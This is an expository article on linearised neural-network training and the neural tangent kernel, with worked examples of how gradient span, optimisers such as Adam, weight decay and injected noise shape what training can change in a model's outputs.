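# Limits of gradient-based predictions under linearised training

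## What does it mean to treat a network's training as linear?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input x, such as an image or a passage of text, and returns an output f(x;θ), where θ is the list of all p parameters. Real networks usually return many numbers at once, but a single number, such as the score for one class, is enough to explain the ideas. Training means changing θ until the outputs on a fixed set of examples are close to their targets.

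A loss function measures how far off the outputs are. For training inputs x₁, …, xₙ with targets y₁, …, yₙ, the squared loss is

L(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ;θ) − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent lowers this number in many small steps, each in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. To find that direction one needs the output gradient g(xᵢ) of every training example: the vector of derivatives of the output on xᵢ with respect to all p parameters. Each entry is the rate at which the output would rise if one nudged that parameter upwards. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is just the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the current error f(xᵢ;θ) − yᵢ. (Plain "gradient" means the output gradient; the other one is the "loss gradient".)

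A network's output gradients depend on its parameters θ, so they change during training, and a measurement taken at the start may not hold later. Treating training as linear means ignoring that change and using the gradients from one fixed point throughout. We can then calculate the whole course of training and ask which changes in the network's output can be predicted from those gradients and which cannot. Anyone who uses gradients to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data relies on some answer to this question.

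### The linearised model

Fix a point θ₀, usually the random initial parameters or the parameters of a pretrained network. The linearised model is the first-order Taylor approximation of the network around that point:

f(x;θ) ≈ f(x;θ₀) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀)

Here g(x) is the gradient at θ₀, and the dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Training changes only the second term.

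The toy network f(x) = a·tanh(bx) has two parameters, a and b. At a = b = 1, the gradient of its output with respect to (a, b) is (tanh x, x(1 − tanh² x)). For x = 1, the output is 0.762 and the derivative with respect to b is 0.420. If b increases to 1.1, the linearised model gives 0.804, and the true output is 0.800. If b increases to 3, the linearised model gives 1.602, but the true output is 0.995 and cannot exceed 1 while a = 1. The approximation is accurate only near the starting parameters, and most of the theory is about how far from them it stays accurate.

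Both entries of that gradient are nonlinear functions of x, so the linearised model is linear in its parameters but not in its input. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) stresses that the model's features, which are the entries of g(x), generally depend nonlinearly on x. A linearised network can therefore still fit curves to the data.

### How the outputs move

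Suppose gradient descent takes one small step on a single training example x′. The parameters move along g(x′), by an amount proportional to the learning rate η and to the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The output on some other input x then changes, to first order, by

−η × (loss derivative at x′) × g(x)·g(x′)

Yang and Littwin (2021), in *Tensor Programs IIb*, begin from this formula. Its last factor is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced:

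K(x,x′) = g(x)·g(x′)

If the kernel between x and x′ is positive, a step on x′ that raises the output there also raises the output on x. If the kernel is zero, a step on x′ doesn't change the output on x.

Now let the steps become so small that training is a continuous flow in time t. Under squared loss, the parameters move at the rate −η Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) g(xᵢ). Taking the inner product with g(x) gives the rate of change of any output:

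df(x)/dt = −η Σᵢ K(x,xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

The parameters no longer appear in this equation. It also holds for a real network if we recompute the kernel from the current gradients at every moment. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (Golikov, 2020) points out that the kernels of realistic finite networks drift. In the linearised model, the kernel is constant and the equation has an exact solution.

Collect the training outputs at time t in a vector **f**ₜ, the targets in **y**, and the kernel values between training inputs in an n × n matrix K. Then

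**f**ₜ = **y** + exp(−ηKt) (**f**₀ − **y**)

The matrix exponential acts separately on each of K's n perpendicular eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a pattern of errors across the training set, and the part of the initial error that follows a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks by the factor exp(−ηλt), so patterns with larger eigenvalues disappear faster. Jacot and colleagues took this as a reason to stop training early, before the model fits the slower patterns, which may be noisy. If training takes separate steps rather than following a continuous flow, (I − ηK)ᵐ replaces the exponential after m steps, where I is the identity matrix.

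For an arbitrary input x, let **k**(x) be the list of its n kernel values with the training inputs. The solution, which Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, give in an equivalent form, is

fₜ(x) = f₀(x) + **k**(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (I − exp(−ηKt)) (**y** − **f**₀)

As training time goes to infinity, the exponential vanishes and the network's output on x becomes f₀(x) + **k**(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (**y** − **f**₀). This is kernel regression, a method much older than deep learning, with a kernel determined by the network's architecture and parameters. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the computational burden to inverting K, which takes computation that grows as the cube of the number of training examples. With only one training example, the change in the output on x is K(x,x₁)/K(x₁,x₁) times the change in the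 output on x₁.

The simple exponential solution holds only for squared loss. With other losses, the kernel is still constant and the model is still exactly linear in its parameters, but the outputs follow a nonlinear equation because their rate of change depends nonlinearly on the error.

### Span, projection and pseudo-inverse

We can picture each gradient as an arrow in a space with p dimensions, one for each parameter. The span of a set of arrows is everything one can reach by stretching, shrinking, reversing and adding them. For example, two arrows lying on a table at an angle to each other span the plane of the tabletop. The training span is the span of the gradients of all the training inputs. It has at most n dimensions, however large p is.

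Two vectors are orthogonal when their inner product is zero, which geometrically means they meet at a right angle. For example, a vertical pole is orthogonal to every arrow lying flat on the table.

Projection splits an arrow into a part inside the span and a part orthogonal to it. If a stick slants up from a table with one end touching the surface, and a lamp shines straight down on it, the shadow is the projection and the vertical line from the shadow's tip to the stick's tip is the remainder. Projecting a test input's gradient onto the span of the training gradients likewise gives an in-span part, which corresponds to the shadow, and an out-of-span part, which corresponds to the remainder. The out-of-span part is orthogonal to every training gradient, and this determines what training can do to that input.

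The pseudo-inverse is the closest substitute for an inverse when a matrix has none. If the rows of an n × p matrix G are the training gradients, multiplying G by a parameter change gives the resulting changes in the n training outputs under the linearised model. With more parameters than examples, many parameter changes have the same effect on those outputs. The pseudo-inverse G⁺ gives the shortest parameter change that produces the desired output changes or, if none produces them exactly, the shortest of those that come closest. For a symmetric matrix such as K = GGᵀ, the pseudo-inverse has the same eigenvectors, with each nonzero eigenvalue replaced by its reciprocal and the zeros left at zero. The projection onto the training span is G⁺G, which equals GᵀK⁺G.

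The kernel matrix K has a zero eigenvalue if, for example, two training inputs have identical gradients. If the model also starts with equal outputs on both inputs, linearised training cannot give them different outputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that linearised training cannot fit arbitrary labels when K is singular, meaning that it has a zero eigenvalue. The solution for fₜ(x) still holds in that case, with the pseudoinverse K⁺ in place of K⁻¹.

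### When the approximation holds

Any smooth network follows its linearisation for the first few steps. Chizat and colleagues use the name lazy training for the less expected case in which the two stay close until training stops. For squared loss they give a rough test, which asks whether the quantity

(distance from initial outputs to targets) × (size of second derivatives) / (size of first derivatives)²

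is much smaller than 1. The reasoning is that the parameters have to travel far enough to close the gap to the targets, and steep first derivatives make that journey short. Curvature is what spoils the approximation on the way. All three ingredients are local to θ₀, so the test makes sense for a pretrained starting point as well as a random one. It is sufficient and not necessary: training can be lazy even where the quantity is large.

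The best-known way to make the linearisation error small is to make the network very wide. Jacot and colleagues studied fully connected networks with randomly drawn weights, scaled by dividing each layer's contribution by the square root of its width. As the widths go to infinity, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) at initialisation stops depending on the random draw, and it stays constant during training. Lee and colleagues showed that the gap between the network's output and the linearised output stays of order 1/√width throughout training, given squared loss, a small enough learning rate and a limiting kernel whose eigenvalues are all positive. Each weight barely moves, but there are so many of them that together they change the output by a finite amount. Yang and Littwin extended the infinite-width result to essentially all standard architectures, including transformers.

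These limit theorems hold the data set fixed as the width grows, so they don't establish how much data a network of a given width can fit while its training stays linearised. For a network with one hidden layer, Jordan proves in an undated note that training stays linearised if the number of examples grows more slowly than the fourth root of the width, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a width of 10,000, the fourth root is 10. The proof gives a sufficient condition and leaves constants unspecified, so this figure doesn't estimate where the approximation breaks down, but it suggests how far a guarantee can be from ordinary practice.

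Width isn't essential, though. Chizat and colleagues show that nearly any smooth model becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large factor α. To shift the scaled output by one unit, the parameters need to move only about 1/α. The linear term then contributes about α × 1/α = 1 to the shift, while the quadratic term contributes about α × 1/α² = 1/α, which vanishes as α grows. Subtracting the network's initial output, or pairing each hidden neuron with a copy of opposite sign, makes the output start at zero. On this account, laziness depends on scale, and changing the width is one of several ways to set it.

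The remaining option is to constrain the parameters to stay near θ₀, which matters most for classification. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. If the target probability is 100 per cent, no finite output can reach it, so the outputs grow without limit and the parameters eventually leave the region where the linearisation is accurate. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* that a penalty on the squared distance from θ₀ prevents this in wide networks. The penalty is unnecessary if the targets give every class some positive probability, as in label smoothing, a common technique that lowers the target for the correct class from 100 per cent to about 95 per cent.

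This does not imply that networks used in practice are lazy. Halverson objects that in the infinite-width limit the internal representations stay near their random starting values, which "cannot be the crux of deep learning". In the opposite regime, called feature learning, the gradients change substantially during training. How close real training comes to either regime is an empirical question.

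### Three things called linear

Much confusion in this area comes from using the word "linear" in several senses. A model can be linear in its input, like a straight-line fit, or linear in its parameters, like the linearised model. Neither implies the other. For example, the deep linear networks that Lee and colleagues mention stack layers with no nonlinearity between them, so the output is linear in the input but not in the parameters, which multiply one another.

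The other use concerns the training data. Each training example has a weight in the loss, normally 1, and the trained model can be treated as a function of those weights. Removing an example means setting its weight to 0. Influence functions estimate the effect of a removal without retraining, by assuming that the trained model changes linearly with the weights. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (Sun and Valaee, 2026) describes the method as a first-order Taylor approximation to the parameters that retraining would produce.

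That assumption can fail even when the model is perfectly linear in its parameters. Suppose a model's only parameter is θ, which it outputs for every input, and it is trained with squared loss on the targets 0, 0 and 3. The best θ is their mean, 1. The derivative of that mean with respect to the weight of the third example is 2/3, so the linear estimate is that removing the example lowers θ to 1/3, but retraining without it gives 0. With n examples, the estimated change is (n − 1)/n of the true change, so for this model the error is serious in a small data set but becomes negligible as the data set grows. A better linearisation of the network would not reduce this error.

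## Which part of a test input's gradient can training act on?

Training can change a linearised model's output on a test input only through the in-span part of that input's gradient. The proof takes a few lines and uses little beyond the chain rule. A model with three parameters and two training examples is enough to follow every step. Let the training gradients be

g(x₁) = (1, 0, 0) and g(x₂) = (1, 1, 0)

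Training has to raise the model's output by 2 on x₁ and by 3 on x₂ to reach the targets. The test input x has the gradient (1, 2, 5).

Combining the two training gradients gives every vector of the form (a, b, 0), so the training span is the plane in which the third entry is zero. The in-span part of the test gradient is (1, 2, 0), and the out-of-span part is (0, 0, 5). The third parameter has a large effect on the test output and none on either training output.

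### The proof

Write the training loss as L(θ) = Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ;θ), yᵢ), where ℓ is any differentiable function of the output. The parameters affect the loss only through the training outputs, so by the chain rule the loss gradient is

∇L(θ) = Σᵢ rᵢ g(xᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the derivative of ℓ with respect to the output on xᵢ. For squared loss it is the error. Another loss would give different rᵢ, but they would multiply the same vectors, which stay fixed throughout training in the linearised model. A step of gradient descent is −η times this sum, so every step is a linear combination of training gradients.

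Now add up the steps. A sum of linear combinations is another linear combination, so after t steps

θₜ − θ₀ = Σᵢ cᵢ g(xᵢ)

where cᵢ is −η times the sum of all the values that rᵢ has taken so far. The displacement θₜ − θ₀ therefore lies in the training span.

Finally, split the test gradient into its in-span part g∥(x) and its out-of-span part g⊥(x). The linearised model gives

fₜ(x) − f₀(x) = g∥(x)·(θₜ − θ₀) + g⊥(x)·(θₜ − θ₀)

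Since g⊥(x) is orthogonal to every training gradient, it is orthogonal to every combination of them. The last term is zero, which leaves

fₜ(x) − f₀(x) = g∥(x)·(θₜ − θ₀)

In the example, suppose the outputs start at 0, the loss is squared error and η is 0.1. The errors are −2 and −3, so the loss gradient is −2(1, 0, 0) − 3(1, 1, 0) = (−5, −3, 0) and the first step is (0.5, 0.3, 0). This raises the test output by 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1. The next step brings the total displacement to (0.87, 0.52, 0) and the total test change to 1.91. Training converges to a displacement of (2, 1, 0), which fits both examples and changes the test output by 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. The third parameter never moves, so the test output would still change by 4 if the 5 in the test gradient were 500.

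The argument comes from the study of models that are linear in their inputs, where the inputs take the place of the gradients. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presents it for these models, and *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends it to linearised networks.

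### Minibatches, momentum, early stopping and other losses

Most people compute each step from a minibatch, a small random sample of the training examples. Using a minibatch sets some of the coefficients in that step to zero and changes nothing else in the proof. Suppose the steps in the example alternate between x₁ and x₂, each large enough to fit the current input exactly. The displacement then zigzags within the plane through (2, 0, 0), (2.5, 0.5, 0), (2, 0.5, 0) and (2.25, 0.75, 0), and converges to (2, 1, 0).

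Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, so each step combines present and past loss gradients. Nesterov's variant computes the loss gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current parameters, which changes the numbers rᵢ but not the vectors g(xᵢ). Gunasekar and colleagues state the momentum result for parameters that start at zero. Their argument also applies to a linearised model, because the displacement from the initial parameters always starts at zero.

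The momentum must also start at zero, which may not hold if a fine-tuning run inherits it from earlier training. If the last step before fine-tuning was (0, 0, 0.01) and each step keeps 90 per cent of the one before, the third parameter moves a further 0.09 in total. This changes the test output by 0.45, though no fine-tuning example caused the change.

The proof sums the steps up to an arbitrary time, so it also covers early stopping. Stopping early changes how much the in-span part has contributed, but it can't make the out-of-span part contribute.

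Under the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, the displacement grows without limit but stays inside the span. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows that its direction converges to the max-margin classifier, the direction that keeps even the worst-classified training example as far as possible on the correct side. If x₁ belongs to the positive class and x₂ to the negative class, that direction is (1, −2, 0). Its inner product with the test gradient is −3, so the model eventually classifies the test input as negative, and the 5 again has no effect. A real network stops following its linearisation long before this limit because, as Zhai and colleagues point out, its gradients grow along with its parameters.

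### The kernel form

The coefficients cᵢ offer a second route to the same answer. Taking the inner product of the displacement with g(x) gives

fₜ(x) − f₀(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ K(x,xᵢ)

In the example, K(x₁,x₁) = 1, K(x₁,x₂) = 1 and K(x₂,x₂) = 2. Fitting the training data requires c₁ + c₂ = 2 and c₁ + 2c₂ = 3, so both coefficients are 1. The kernel values between the test input and the two training inputs are 1 and 3, so the change is 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 4, as before. The 5 drops out of these inner products and affects only K(x,x) = 30, which the formula doesn't use.

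One can therefore predict the result of linearised training without storing the test gradient. Google's *Source code for neural_tangents._src.predict*, part of a library for computing with these kernels, does this for any loss, with or without momentum, and at any training time. It takes the kernel values and the initial outputs as inputs, and adds the initial test output as a separate term.

In *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar use the terms of this sum to explain a model's output. They treat cᵢK(x,xᵢ) as the contribution of training example i, where cᵢ is the example's weight and K(x,xᵢ) is its similarity to the test input. For minibatch training, they calculate the weight by multiplying the loss derivative by the learning rate at each step that used the example and adding the results.

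These contributions are not always unique. If we add a third training input with gradient (2, 1, 0) and a required change of 5, the coefficients (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) produce the same displacement, (2, 1, 0), and the same test change of 4. Under the first set, the change comes from x₁ and x₂, while under the second it comes only from the new input. This ambiguity arises whenever the kernel matrix is singular. Tsai and colleagues prove that it never affects the predictions. However, it does affect any explanation that treats the coefficients as the actual contributions of the training inputs.

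### Why gradient descent gives 4

Any displacement (2, 1, c) fits both training examples perfectly and changes the test output by 4 + 5c. The change is 9 when c = 1 and 0 when c = −0.8, and c can take any value, so the training data don't constrain the test output at all. The change of 4 comes from the choice of gradient descent, which keeps the third parameter where it started (c = 0).

Gradient descent finds the fitting parameters closest to the starting point. The squared length of the displacement (2, 1, c) is 5 + c², which is smallest at c = 0. The same holds for any number of parameters. Only one displacement in the training span can fit the data, because the difference between two such displacements would be both in the span and orthogonal to every training gradient, so it must be zero. Every other solution adds a nonzero vector orthogonal to the span, which makes the displacement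 longer by Pythagoras's theorem.

This is the minimum-norm solution, the pseudo-inverse G⁺ times the required output changes. The norm measures displacement from θ₀, so this is the solution nearest to θ₀, and it is the one nearest to zero only if training starts at zero. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) lists several common methods that reach this solution under squared loss, including stochastic gradient descent, momentum methods and the conjugate gradient method.

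Zhai and colleagues apply the uniqueness of this solution to the common practice of giving extra weight to training examples from small groups in the hope that the model will do better on those groups. These weights multiply the numbers rᵢ but don't change the span. If the training gradients are linearly independent and training still fits every example exactly, the linearised model ends at the same parameters for any positive weights.

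One experiment tried this with a linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, fixed reweighting and a method that adjusts the example weights during training all converged to the same parameters. The experiment is too small to be more than a demonstration, but the theorem doesn't depend on it.

For wide networks under squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that weighted and unweighted training end with nearly equal outputs. They had to repair flaws they found in Lee and colleagues' proof that wide networks follow their linearisation, which they did by starting the output layer's weights at zero. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, later recovered the original results with a different method.

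The kernel sum also appears in the representer theorem, a classical result about kernel methods. It states that the function minimising a training loss plus a penalty on the function's norm is a weighted sum of the kernel functions K(·,xᵢ), one for each training input. This holds for the linearised model because adding an out-of-span vector to the displacement increases the penalty without changing the training outputs, so the minimiser contains no such vector.

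So the same formula can hold for two reasons. If training penalises the displacement, an out-of-span part would increase the penalty without improving the fit to the training data, so any optimiser that reaches the minimum ends with none. Without a penalty, an out-of-span part would leave the objective unchanged, and it is absent only because gradient descent never introduced it. An optimiser that takes different steps may give a different answer.

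### What training ignores and what the model ignores

The theorem applies only to the change in the output during training. The out-of-span part of the gradient contributes nothing to that change, but the output also includes the initial value f₀(x), which depends on the whole input.

Suppose the model in the example is exactly θ·g(x), with θ₀ = (0, 0, 0.2). Its initial output is 0 on both training inputs and 5 × 0.2 = 1 on the test input. Training adds 4 to the test output, bringing it to 5. The third entry of the test gradient therefore affects the prediction through the third parameter's initial value, which the training examples do not change.

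This leftover is noise in a randomly initialised network, but in a pretrained network it may be the most useful part of the output, since it carries over what earlier training produced. The initial function also affects the prediction through the training inputs, because the change required at each one is the target minus the initial output.

Researchers can avoid the leftover by making the network's output start at zero, as in the constructions for lazy training. *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data* (Hu, Li and Yu, 2019) does this by taking the difference between two identically initialised copies of the network, each scaled by 1/√2 to keep the kernel the same. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues shift the network so that it starts from any function they choose. If a test gradient lies entirely outside the training span, the trained model still returns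 that function's value at the test input.

The theorem and these constructions assume that the gradients are fixed. In a real network, each step lies in the span of the current training gradients, but that span changes as the gradients do. The total displacement is then a sum of steps from different spans and need not lie in any of them.

### Adam and other rescaled steps

The optimiser Adam divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of that parameter's loss gradients. In 2017 Wilson and colleagues described Adam as the default in many deep-learning frameworks, so this exception matters more than any other.

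The three-parameter example doesn't show how Adam can differ from gradient descent, because the third parameter's loss gradient is exactly zero at every step and stays zero when Adam rescales it. Adam therefore stays in the plane and, if it fits the data, ends at (2, 1, 0), like gradient descent.

The difference appears when the span is not aligned with the parameter axes. Suppose a model has two parameters and one training input, with gradient (2, 1) and a required output change of 3. The test gradient is (1, −2), which is orthogonal to (2, 1) and therefore has no component in the span. Gradient descent moves along (2, 1) and stops after changing the parameters by (1.2, 0.6). The test output changes by 1.2 − 2 × 0.6 = 0, as the theorem requires.

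The first parameter's loss gradient is always twice the second's, but Adam's rescaling cancels this factor, so both parameters move equally far and end at (1, 1). (We neglect the tiny constant Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero.) These values fit the training example, since 2 + 1 = 3, but they change the test output by 1 − 2 = −1.

Coordinate descent, which at each step moves only the parameter with the largest loss gradient, would end at (1.5, 0) and raise the test output by 1.5. All three methods fit the training data perfectly, but they change the test output by different amounts, and not all in the same direction.

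Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, give a general formula for methods that multiply the loss gradient by a fixed positive definite matrix P, known as a preconditioner. Translated to the linearised model, the final displacement under squared loss is

θ − θ₀ = PGᵀ(GPGᵀ)⁻¹ × (required output changes)

If P is the identity matrix, this is the minimum-norm solution. Otherwise the displacement lies in the span of the vectors P g(xᵢ), which can point outside the training span. In the three-parameter example, suppose P has ones on its diagonal and 0.5 in the two entries that link the first and third parameters. P then maps the training gradients to (1, 0, 0.5) and (1, 1, 0.5). The combination that fits the data is their sum, (2, 1, 1), so the test output changes by 9 instead of 4.

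Whether a preconditioner takes updates outside the training span depends on what it is computed from. Natural gradient descent uses the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each direction in parameter space. Amari and colleagues find that if this matrix is estimated from the training inputs alone, with or without damping, the final solution is the same as for gradient descent. They report the same for the full-matrix version of AdaGrad, an older relative of Adam. Such matrices map the training span into itself. The Fisher matrix of the whole input distribution generally doesn't, because it contains information about inputs outside the training set. It can be estimated from extra unlabelled data, so the movement it causes outside the span is based on evidence. Adam's movement outside the span is based only on how the network happens to divide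 its function among individual parameters.

Some methods don't have a fixed answer of this kind. Gunasekar and colleagues show that for certain versions of natural gradient descent and steepest descent, the step size affects which solution training reaches among those that fit the training data.

Optimisers that leave the span of the training gradients can predict better or worse than gradient descent. Wilson and colleagues constructed a classification problem with one useful feature, two constant features and several features unique to each training example. Adam and two similar methods gave parameters of equal size to all the features that mattered in training, so they classified every new example as positive. Gradient descent classified new examples correctly. In the simulations in *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020), adaptive methods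 also did not reach the minimum-norm solution, but they predicted better than gradient descent more often than not.

Amari and colleagues' analysis suggests why such comparisons conflict. Natural gradient descent with the full Fisher matrix works best when labels are noisy, while gradient descent does better when labels are clean and the true signal is spread evenly over all directions. The training data give no reason to prefer a solution just because it has minimum norm.

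### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty of ½β‖θ‖² to the loss, where β sets its strength. Each step also includes −ηβθ, which pulls the parameters towards zero. This term depends on the parameters, which usually start with a component outside the training span.

Suppose the three-parameter model starts at θ₀ = (0, 0, 0.4), with the same required changes of 2 and 3. No training example affects the third parameter, so decay multiplies it by 1 − ηβ at every step and it approaches zero. If the decay is weak, the first two parameters end close to 2 and 1. The total displacement is then close to (2, 1, −0.4), and the test output changes by about 4 − 5 × 0.4 = 2.

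This can take a long time. With η = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the third parameter is still at about 90 per cent of its initial value after 1,000 steps, and the decay has lowered the test output by only 0.19. So the theorem may still be a good approximation for a short fine-tuning run with weak decay.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) reports the effect in networks trained on images of handwritten digits. Pixels near the edges of these images are always black, so the first-layer weights for those pixels don't affect the training outputs. These weights keep their initial values without regularisation and go to zero with weight decay. Weight decay is useful here because, once the weights are zero, noise in those pixels of a test image doesn't affect the network. Adam gave similar results to stochastic gradient descent, as expected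 when the loss gradients are exactly zero.

Decay towards the starting weights behaves differently. The penalty is now ½β‖θ − θ₀‖², and each step includes −ηβ(θ − θ₀). If the displacement lies in the span, this pull does too. Since the displacement starts at zero, it never leaves. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues derive the result of training the linearised model to convergence:

f(x) = f₀(x) + **k**(x)ᵀ (K + βI)⁻¹ (**y** − **f**₀)

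This is kernel ridge regression, which fits the training data less tightly as β grows. With β = 1, the coefficients in the example fall from (1, 1) to (0.6, 0.8). The displacement is (1.4, 0.8, 0), so the third parameter still does not change. The training outputs change by 1.4 and 2.2, short of the required 2 and 3, and the test output changes by 3 instead of 4.

Hu and colleagues found an equivalent method that makes the coefficients visible. They give each training example its own adjustable number bᵢ and train the network so that its output plus a multiple of bᵢ matches the target. In the worked example, with the multiple set to 1, training ends with b₁ = 0.6 and b₂ = 0.8. These are the two kernel coefficients, and also the amounts by which the network misses its targets. They added bᵢ to absorb errors in the labels, and users discard it after training.

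Hu and colleagues assumed that a wide network would follow its linearisation under this penalty. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues proved that it does, with a gap between the two that shrinks as one over the square root of the width, up to logarithmic factors. Zhai and colleagues show that if the penalty is weak enough for a wide network's training loss to still fall below a small number ε, it changes the final outputs by at most about √ε compared with unpenalised training.

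Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, apply the same penalty around pretrained weights. Their theory uses the representer form, but their training procedure switches off the pull toward the starting weights when the loss gradient indicates that moving further away would reduce the loss. Switching it off for all parameters together keeps the displacement in the span, but they also describe doing so separately for each parameter, which can take the displacement out of the span. In the two-parameter example, shrinking only the second entry of (1.2, 0.6) gives (1.2, 0.5), which is no longer a multiple of (2, 1).

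### Injected noise

Parameter updates stay inside the span of the training gradients when minibatches are random, because sampling only changes which gradients a step combines. They also stay inside when the targets contain random errors, since these affect only the numbers rᵢ. Noise added directly to the parameters does not stay inside the span.

Suppose each step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every parameter. Training counteracts the noise in the first two parameters because that noise worsens the fit, but nothing counteracts it in the third. After 100 steps, the third parameter has drifted by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01 × √100 = 0.1, which adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the test output. The drift keeps growing until training stops or some form of decay limits it.

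Bayesian neural networks include such noise deliberately. They draw many sets of parameters at random rather than settling on one, favouring sets that fit the data and are plausible under a chosen prior distribution. Izmailov and colleagues prove that if a weight has no effect on the training outputs and the prior treats it as independent of the other weights, its value is a random draw from the prior. If the prior for the third parameter in the example has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the change in the test output has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 5 across draws.

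In a linearised model, averaging the predictions over many draws cancels these deviations and the mean is 4 again, but they need not cancel in a real network, where they pass through nonlinear layers. Izmailov and colleagues report that the averaged Bayesian network reached 44 per cent accuracy on the most heavily pixelated version of a standard image-classification test, compared with 69 per cent for ordinary training with weight decay. On clean images, the Bayesian network was over five percentage points better.

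## What does this imply about the features of the input itself?

The span theorem is about gradients, but people usually want to know about inputs, such as which pixels or words a model can learn to use. In linear regression the gradient and the input are the same, because the gradient of the output w·x with respect to the weights w is x. We can therefore treat the gradients in the running example as inputs with three features each. The third feature is zero in both training inputs, so its weight keeps its initial value.

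In a neural network, each gradient entry usually depends on many input features at once, so how training can use an unfamiliar feature depends on the architecture.

### Absent, paired and repeated features

Suppose a spam filter is a linear regression on word counts, and no training email contains the word "tulip". If the weight for "tulip" starts at 0.3, it stays at 0.3. Each "tulip" in a test email then raises its spam score by 0.3, even though no training example supports this.

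A direction can be absent from the training data even when every feature is present. Suppose "Hong" and "Kong" each appear once in every training email, the target is 1 and both weights start at zero. Every gradient is a multiple of (1, 1), so training moves both weights equally, to 0.5 each, and a test email with "Kong" alone scores 0.5. Weights of (1, 0) or (0, 1) would fit the training data just as well, because these solutions differ only along (1, −1), which is orthogonal to every training input.

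The equal split depends on the features' units. If the second feature always equals 2 when the first equals 1, the gradient is (1, 2) and the minimum-norm fit is (0.2, 0.4). The second feature then accounts for 0.8 of the output and the first for 0.2. Adam would move both weights equally, to 1/3, which gives the first feature a third of the output.

Repeating a feature has a similar effect. Suppose a model has one copy of feature a and three copies of feature b, each with its own weight. All four are active together in training, and the target is 1. The gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1), so every weight ends at 1/4. A test input with a alone then scores 0.25 and one with b alone scores 0.75, although the two features predicted the target equally well in training.

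A network can duplicate a feature without anyone intending it, because many of its parameters can respond to the same property of the input, and their contributions add up in the kernel. This also affects the speed of learning. If one training example contains a alone and another contains b alone, both with target 1, the model eventually fits both. But the kernel value is 1 for a and 3 for b, so when the output on a has reached 0.39, the output on b has already reached 0.78, and stopping early leaves b better fitted than a.

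Once training has converged, repetition affects only what the training data leave undetermined. If we added a second example with a alone and target 0, a's weight would go to 0 and the weight of each copy of b would go to 1/3.

### Unfamiliar directions in wide networks

If a very wide, fully connected network has no biases and its initial weights are independent draws from a normal distribution, the distribution of those weights is the same in every direction. Rotating all the inputs together therefore leaves the infinite-width kernel unchanged, a property that Kim (2025) uses in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*. K(x,x′) can depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and their inner product, because these determine every property of the pair that rotation preserves.

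A test input is the sum of a part inside the span of the training inputs and a part orthogonal to all of them. The orthogonal part adds nothing to the inner products with the training inputs. It can affect how training changes the output only by increasing the test input's norm.

For a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs (units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), the kernel has a simple formula. If φ is the angle between x and x′ in radians, then, up to a constant that depends on the scale of the initial weights,

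K(x,x′) = ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ [sin φ + 2(π − φ) cos φ] / 2π

Suppose the only training input is (1, 0) and training raises its output by 1. Linear regression would also raise the output by 1 on (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 10), because it ignores the unfamiliar second component, which is zero in the training input. The ReLU network raises the output by 0.91 on both (1, 1) and (1, −1), because they have the same length and the same inner product with (1, 0). On (1, 10) it raises the output by 2.12. The ReLU network's change therefore depends on the size of the second component but not on its sign.

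The initial output f₀(x) can still depend on the direction of the unfamiliar part. The rotation argument is exact only in the infinite-width limit, because a finite network's kernel depends on its particular random weights and so varies somewhat with direction.

Convolutional networks behave differently because they apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Suppose the training image has a bright spot on the left and the test image has the same spot on the right, with black everywhere else, so their inner product is zero. In the fully connected network, the formula gives a test change of 1/(2π) ≈ 0.16 for a training change of 1. It gives the same 0.16 for any other image of the same length that shares no bright pixels with the training image.

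A convolutional network that averages the filter responses over all positions has the same gradient for both images, apart from edge effects. The test output therefore changes by the full 1. This result depends on both the sharing and the averaging. If each position had its own random output weights, the contributions to the shared filters would have random signs and cancel on average in a very wide network.

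### Far from the training data

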